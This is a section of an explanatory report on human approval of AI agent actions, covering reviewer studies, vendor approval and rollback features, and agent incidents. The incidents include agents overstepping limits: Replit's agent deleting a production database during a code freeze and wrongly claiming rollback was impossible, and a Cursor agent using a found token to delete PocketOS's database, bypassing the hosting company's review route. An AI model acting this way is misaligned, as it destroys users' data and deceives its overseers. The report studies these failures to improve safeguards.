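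The new display that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested mainly rearranged and highlighted facts that people could already reach, and it didn't help them recognise more errors. The diagram in *From Review to Reuse* did help, and it showed steps and connections that the chat record had left unclear. A preview seems to work when it shows the fact that makes the request wrong, such as the two dates of birth. Presenting the same facts more neatly may save time, but it can also make people overconfident.

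The case for fewer decisions rests largely on Anthropic's experiment, in which testers caught 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only 5% later. If fewer prompts had kept everyone at the early rate, the overall catch rate would have risen only from 13.6% to about 17%. Most of the misses must have had another cause, such as testers not understanding the command or not expecting danger.

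Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, directly tested ways to have people make fewer decisions. In the study, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action, a second relied on a model's review, and a third wrote standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something.

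The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9 but gave less protection. The group with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the unrequested activity than the group that approved everything, and 14.5 points less than the model's review. People had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most of the decisions back to them. They approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. The rules also didn't reliably save time when the time spent writing them was included.

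The study is evidence that cutting the number of prompts isn't enough by itself. It doesn't prove that fewer prompts make people less careful, because the three designs differed in several ways and some people may have been happy to accept an action they hadn't requested.

Giving reviewers fewer decisions may help more if a filter removes mostly harmless requests. Suppose 1% of 10,000 requests are harmful, and a classifier flags 89% of the harmful ones and 0.4% of the rest, the rates Anthropic reported in two separate tests. It would flag 129 requests, of which 89 would be harmful. A reviewer who saw only those requests would have good reason to read each one, and the mix would be closer to that in the study by Hossain and colleagues, where half the requests were unsafe. The other 11 harmful requests would go ahead without human review.

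None of these studies tested the combination of few requests, full previews and people doing their own work. A company could test it on its own staff by planting merges of records known to belong to different people in the reviewer's list, and making sure the system discards them whatever the reviewer clicks. The company would learn far more from the share of planted merges that reviewers refuse, together with the share of good merges they refuse by mistake, than from its approval rate.

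## Deployed products and incident reports

Companies that want an approval point can use existing products instead of starting from a research prototype. These products can pause an agent to wait for an answer, sort its actions by risk, run compensating actions, or restore earlier versions of files. Each product has gaps, most of which its vendor documents. Some well-known incidents show what an agent can do when nothing stops its changes from taking effect.

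### Pausing for an answer

LangGraph is LangChain's software for building agents out of separate steps. LangChain's *Interrupts* explains that a step can pause, save the agent's state, pass a question to the application and wait indefinitely. A reviewer can approve, refuse or edit the request.

When the reviewer's answer arrives, LangGraph reruns the step from the beginning. Suppose one step in our job emails a customer and then asks a reviewer whether to merge the accounts. The customer gets a second email when the reviewer answers, even if the answer is no. LangChain advises developers to put side effects after the pause or make them safe to repeat.

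Running the step again can also attach an answer to the wrong question. If a step asks several questions, LangGraph matches saved answers to questions by their order. Suppose a step reads the list of 40 pairs and asks about each in turn. A clerk removes the first pair from the list just before the reviewer approves it. The step starts again, reads the shorter list and applies the approval to a pair the reviewer hasn't seen. LangChain warns developers not to ask questions in a loop over a list that may change.

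LangChain's basic example proceeds if the person's answer counts as true in Python. Any non-empty text does, so the example proceeds even if the answer is "no". Developers can avoid this by defining a typed schema that LangGraph uses to validate the answer.

Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* describes three ways to pause for human input. An outside tool server can send the user a question, a pause that usually lasts minutes. A workflow can wait months or years for approval without keeping the agent running. In Code Mode, where the model writes a program that calls tools, the system can stop the program just before any call the developer has marked.

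Code Mode records the exact call and its arguments. After approval, it reruns the same program but takes the results of completed calls from a log instead of repeating the calls, so the customer gets only one email. The logged results can be out of date, though. If the program looked up the subscriptions on Monday and the reviewer approves on Friday, the program continues with Monday's subscriptions.

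Cloudflare's sample workflow raises an error if nobody answers within seven days, so an unanswered request counts as refused. Other parts of the sample aren't ready for real use. Its "approve" button records the approver as "admin" no matter who clicks it, and the list of pending requests shows an amount of 0 until the developer supplies the real one.

### Risk tiers and compensation

AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends three tiers. Low-risk, reversible actions run freely, medium-risk actions run while an operator gets a notice, and high-risk or irreversible actions need approval first. A gateway between the agent and its tools enforces the tiers, so an agent that ignores its instructions can't skip approval. If a reviewer doesn't answer in time, AWS recommends passing the request to a second reviewer or falling back to a safe default.

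A person can judge actions in the middle tier only after they happen, so that tier should contain only actions that someone can undo. AWS also recommends showing reviewers the agent's reasoning. Anthropic withholds this reasoning from its automatic classifier in case the reasoning is too persuasive.

Restate's software, which resumes long-running programs after a crash, supports sagas for agents. In Restate's travel example, each tool adds a cancellation to a list before making its booking. If a later booking fails permanently, the program runs the cancellations in reverse order. A cancellation may therefore run for a booking that never happened, or run twice after a crash. Restate tells developers to write cancellations that handle both cases.

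Restate guarantees only that the cancellations will run after an error. As with other sagas, a refusal therefore has to come before the agent finishes, and the developer has to treat it as an error.

### What a checkpoint leaves out

Claude Code saves the state of the code before each user prompt, and the user can later restore the code, the conversation or both. Anthropic lists several kinds of change that this doesn't cover.

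| Change | Does rewinding restore the old version? |
|---|---|
| Claude edits a file with its own editing tools | Yes, while the snapshot exists |
| Claude changes or deletes a file with a shell command | No |
| A subagent, a helper that Claude starts, edits a file | Usually not |
| The user or another session edits a file | Usually not |
| Claude edits a linked file, which can be reached by more than one path | No, but the user gets a warning |

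The gap for shell commands matters most because one short command can delete a whole folder. If our agent writes and runs a script to merge the accounts, rewinding removes the script but leaves the accounts merged.

Claude Code keeps snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session, and by default deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one. Anthropic advises people to keep using version control for permanent history. Kiro, an Amazon coding tool, keeps checkpoints only until the session ends and doesn't track files outside the working folder.

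### Replit: a rollback that the agent ruled out

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. An article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* explains that the app, its database and the agent all ran on Replit. After nine days, Lemkin told the agent to freeze the code. When he came back, it had deleted the production database, which held executives' contact details. The freeze was only an instruction, and the agent still had the access it needed to delete the database.

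Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion in a post that LatestLY reproduces, and called it unacceptable. Replit and Lemkin agree that the data was recovered. The agent had told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible, but Vanlightly recounts that Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and it worked.

According to The Stack, Masad could point to backups and a one-click restore, and the article faults Lemkin for believing the agent. The system had a record of which backups existed, and a better design would have shown it to Lemkin directly instead of leaving him to find out by experiment. Replit has since begun separating development databases from production ones, and Fortune (2025) reports that the company also improved its rollback system and developed a mode in which the agent can only plan.

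### PocketOS: nine seconds and a weekend

A Cursor agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes booking and payment software for car-rental companies. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. PocketOS's founder and its hosting company, Railway, each published an account.

The two accounts agree on how it happened. The agent found an access token, a kind of password for programs, on the computer where it was working. It used the token to send Railway a single request to delete a storage volume, which Railway did without asking anyone to confirm. Railway's dashboard delayed the same deletion by 48 hours so that people could change their minds, but its interface for programs had no delay.

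Other details come only from the founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He writes that the agent was working in staging, a test copy of the system, and was trying to fix a mismatch in login details. The token, which someone had created to manage web addresses, was in an unrelated file. The deletion took nine seconds. Crane wrote about 30 hours later, before anyone had recovered the data. His account differs from the one in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* by Abdelwahab, who works for Railway.

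| | Crane | Abdelwahab |
|---|---|---|
| Why the token could delete a database | Railway offered no narrower tokens | Narrower tokens existed, but Railway didn't make the choice obvious |
| The backups | They were in the same volume and went with it | They looked unavailable, but Railway also kept copies elsewhere |
| The data | PocketOS went back to a three-month-old backup | Railway recovered all of it |

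The accounts differ about the data mostly because they were published at different times. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, appeared two days before Railway's account and lists "significant data loss". Any loss total based on that entry will include data that was recovered.

The data was recovered, but too late to prevent disruption over the weekend. On Saturday, rental companies had no record of the drivers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Some new customers were missing from the restored database, but Stripe was still charging them.

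Crane also published the agent's "confession", in which it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model writes such an explanation afterwards, when asked, so the explanation is weak evidence of what led to the deletion request.

Another customer had already deleted the wrong volume through the same interface on 13 April, while trying to fix a conflict. *PostgresSQL Volume lost* describes the deletion and mentions no AI agent. A Railway employee replied in *Postgress volume lost* that such deletions were immediate and permanent. Railway changed this only after the PocketOS incident. It now delays deletions through either route by 48 hours, and does the same for deletions of backups.

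The delay covers only what Railway itself deletes. After the PocketOS recovery, docrocket-mad asked for the same help in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, because a command inside a database had destroyed a business's tables. docrocket-mad was told that Railway can't reverse individual database commands unless the customer already has backups. Railway offers point-in-time recovery, which archives the database's write-ahead log in separate storage and can restore the data to a chosen moment, but the customer has to turn it on beforehand.

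### A comparison that emptied the live database

*База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"; Antipov, 2026) retells a developer's Reddit post from July 2026. The developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to a website's live database and let it run commands and fix problems by itself.

The agent used Prisma, a tool for managing the structure of databases, to compare two versions of the structure. Prisma does this in a "shadow" database, a scratch copy that it empties first. The agent gave it the address of the live database instead, and Prisma reset all 22 tables, which held users, reviews and almost 130 entries about software tools. Prisma didn't recreate two of the tables because they were missing from the outdated files it used to rebuild the structure. The site was a personal project, and the developer could recover most of the information from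 backups and other sources.

Antipov recommends dry runs and human confirmation for commands like this one. But the command was called "migrate diff" and its purpose was to show differences, so a reviewer would have had good reason to think it only read data. To see the danger, they would have had to notice that the address after the "shadow database" option belonged to the live site.

### Two weaker reports

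In September 2026, a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The post has since disappeared, according to TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine*, so the case is one person's allegation. The allegation doesn't establish whether the developer had approved the command or how many files were recoverable. If the figures are right, the agent deleted about 468 files a second, and nobody could have intervened partway.

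An incident reported in October probably didn't involve an agent. The Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet cited unnamed sources who blamed an AI agent for deleting the finished edit of a season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*. The production company, Mastiff, had allegedly given the agent access to its server (Gil, 2026, *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*). The broadcaster, TV4, at first confirmed only a technical breakdown and knew nothing about any AI involvement (Örn, 2026, *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*).

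Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reports that TV4 then investigated and found that the show was deleted through human error, that a backup had failed and that no AI was involved. TV4 was investigating its own programme, but the finding comes from a named executive, which makes it better evidence than the claims of unnamed sources. The raw footage survives, so editors are re-editing the season for 2027.

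### What might have changed the outcome

The table below is counterfactual. It gives judgements about what a different design would probably have done, and nobody has tested them.

| Incident | What might have stopped it | What might have reversed it | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | A branch of the database for the agent, with a person approving the merge | The rollback did reverse it | The person might have approved the merge |
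| PocketOS | A token that could only manage web addresses | A 48-hour delay on every deletion | The agent might have found another token |
| The emptied database | A private branch, and no login for the live database | Point-in-time recovery | The developer wanted the agent to repair live data |
| The 48,218 files | A private copy of the folder, with a review before merging | A recent copy that the agent couldn't reach | Nobody has established how the deletion happened |
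| The television edit | A delay before deletion | A backup that someone had tested | No agent was involved, so approving an agent's actions would have changed nothing |

A confirmation prompt in the agent's own loop would have been a poor defence for PocketOS. Railway already had a way to hold changes for review, and its own built-in agent used it for destructive operations. Cursor's agent bypassed this by sending a request to the older interface with a token it had found. Crane wants every destructive request to need a confirmation that an agent can't complete. He first suggests making the user type the volume's name, but an agent could do that too. His other suggestion, a message to a person's phone, would work better as long as the agent can't read the phone's messages.

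The 48-hour delay would very likely have worked, because Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes of the deletion. It may be too short if nobody notices a loss until after the weekend.

In all four cases attributed to agents, the damage came from deleting or resetting data in one place. Limited credentials, private copies and delayed deletion are enough to protect against such damage. Two-phase commit and sagas deal with jobs that span several systems, so these incidents provide almost no evidence for or against them.

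### What incident reports can't count

Suppose people run $N$ agent sessions in a year, a session does serious damage with probability $p$, and such damage becomes public with probability $q$. The expected number of public reports is

$$R = N p q.$$

A rise in $R$ may mean that agents have become more dangerous, that more people use them or that journalists have become more interested. Nobody can work out $p$ without $N$ and $q$. Vivid stories are also more likely to be reported. Tom's Hardware published *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, but if a permission check had blocked the deletion, there would have been no incident to report.

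Prevented incidents are therefore almost entirely missing. Vendors could supply some of the missing data. Railway, for example, could publish how many deletions its customers cancel within the 48 hours, and how many of those deletions came from agents. Some customers will have changed their minds, but the number would still be better evidence of the value of a delay than another report of a lost database.

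The incidents also can't show whether a reviewer would have refused. Anthropic's testers approved most of the clearly dangerous commands they saw, and the PocketOS request was probably harder to judge. It identified the volume by a string of letters and digits, with no sign that it was the live database. A reviewer working on a staging task might well have assumed, as the agent said it had, that the volume belonged to staging. To make the danger clear, the prompt would have had to name the company's live bookings and the backups stored with them.
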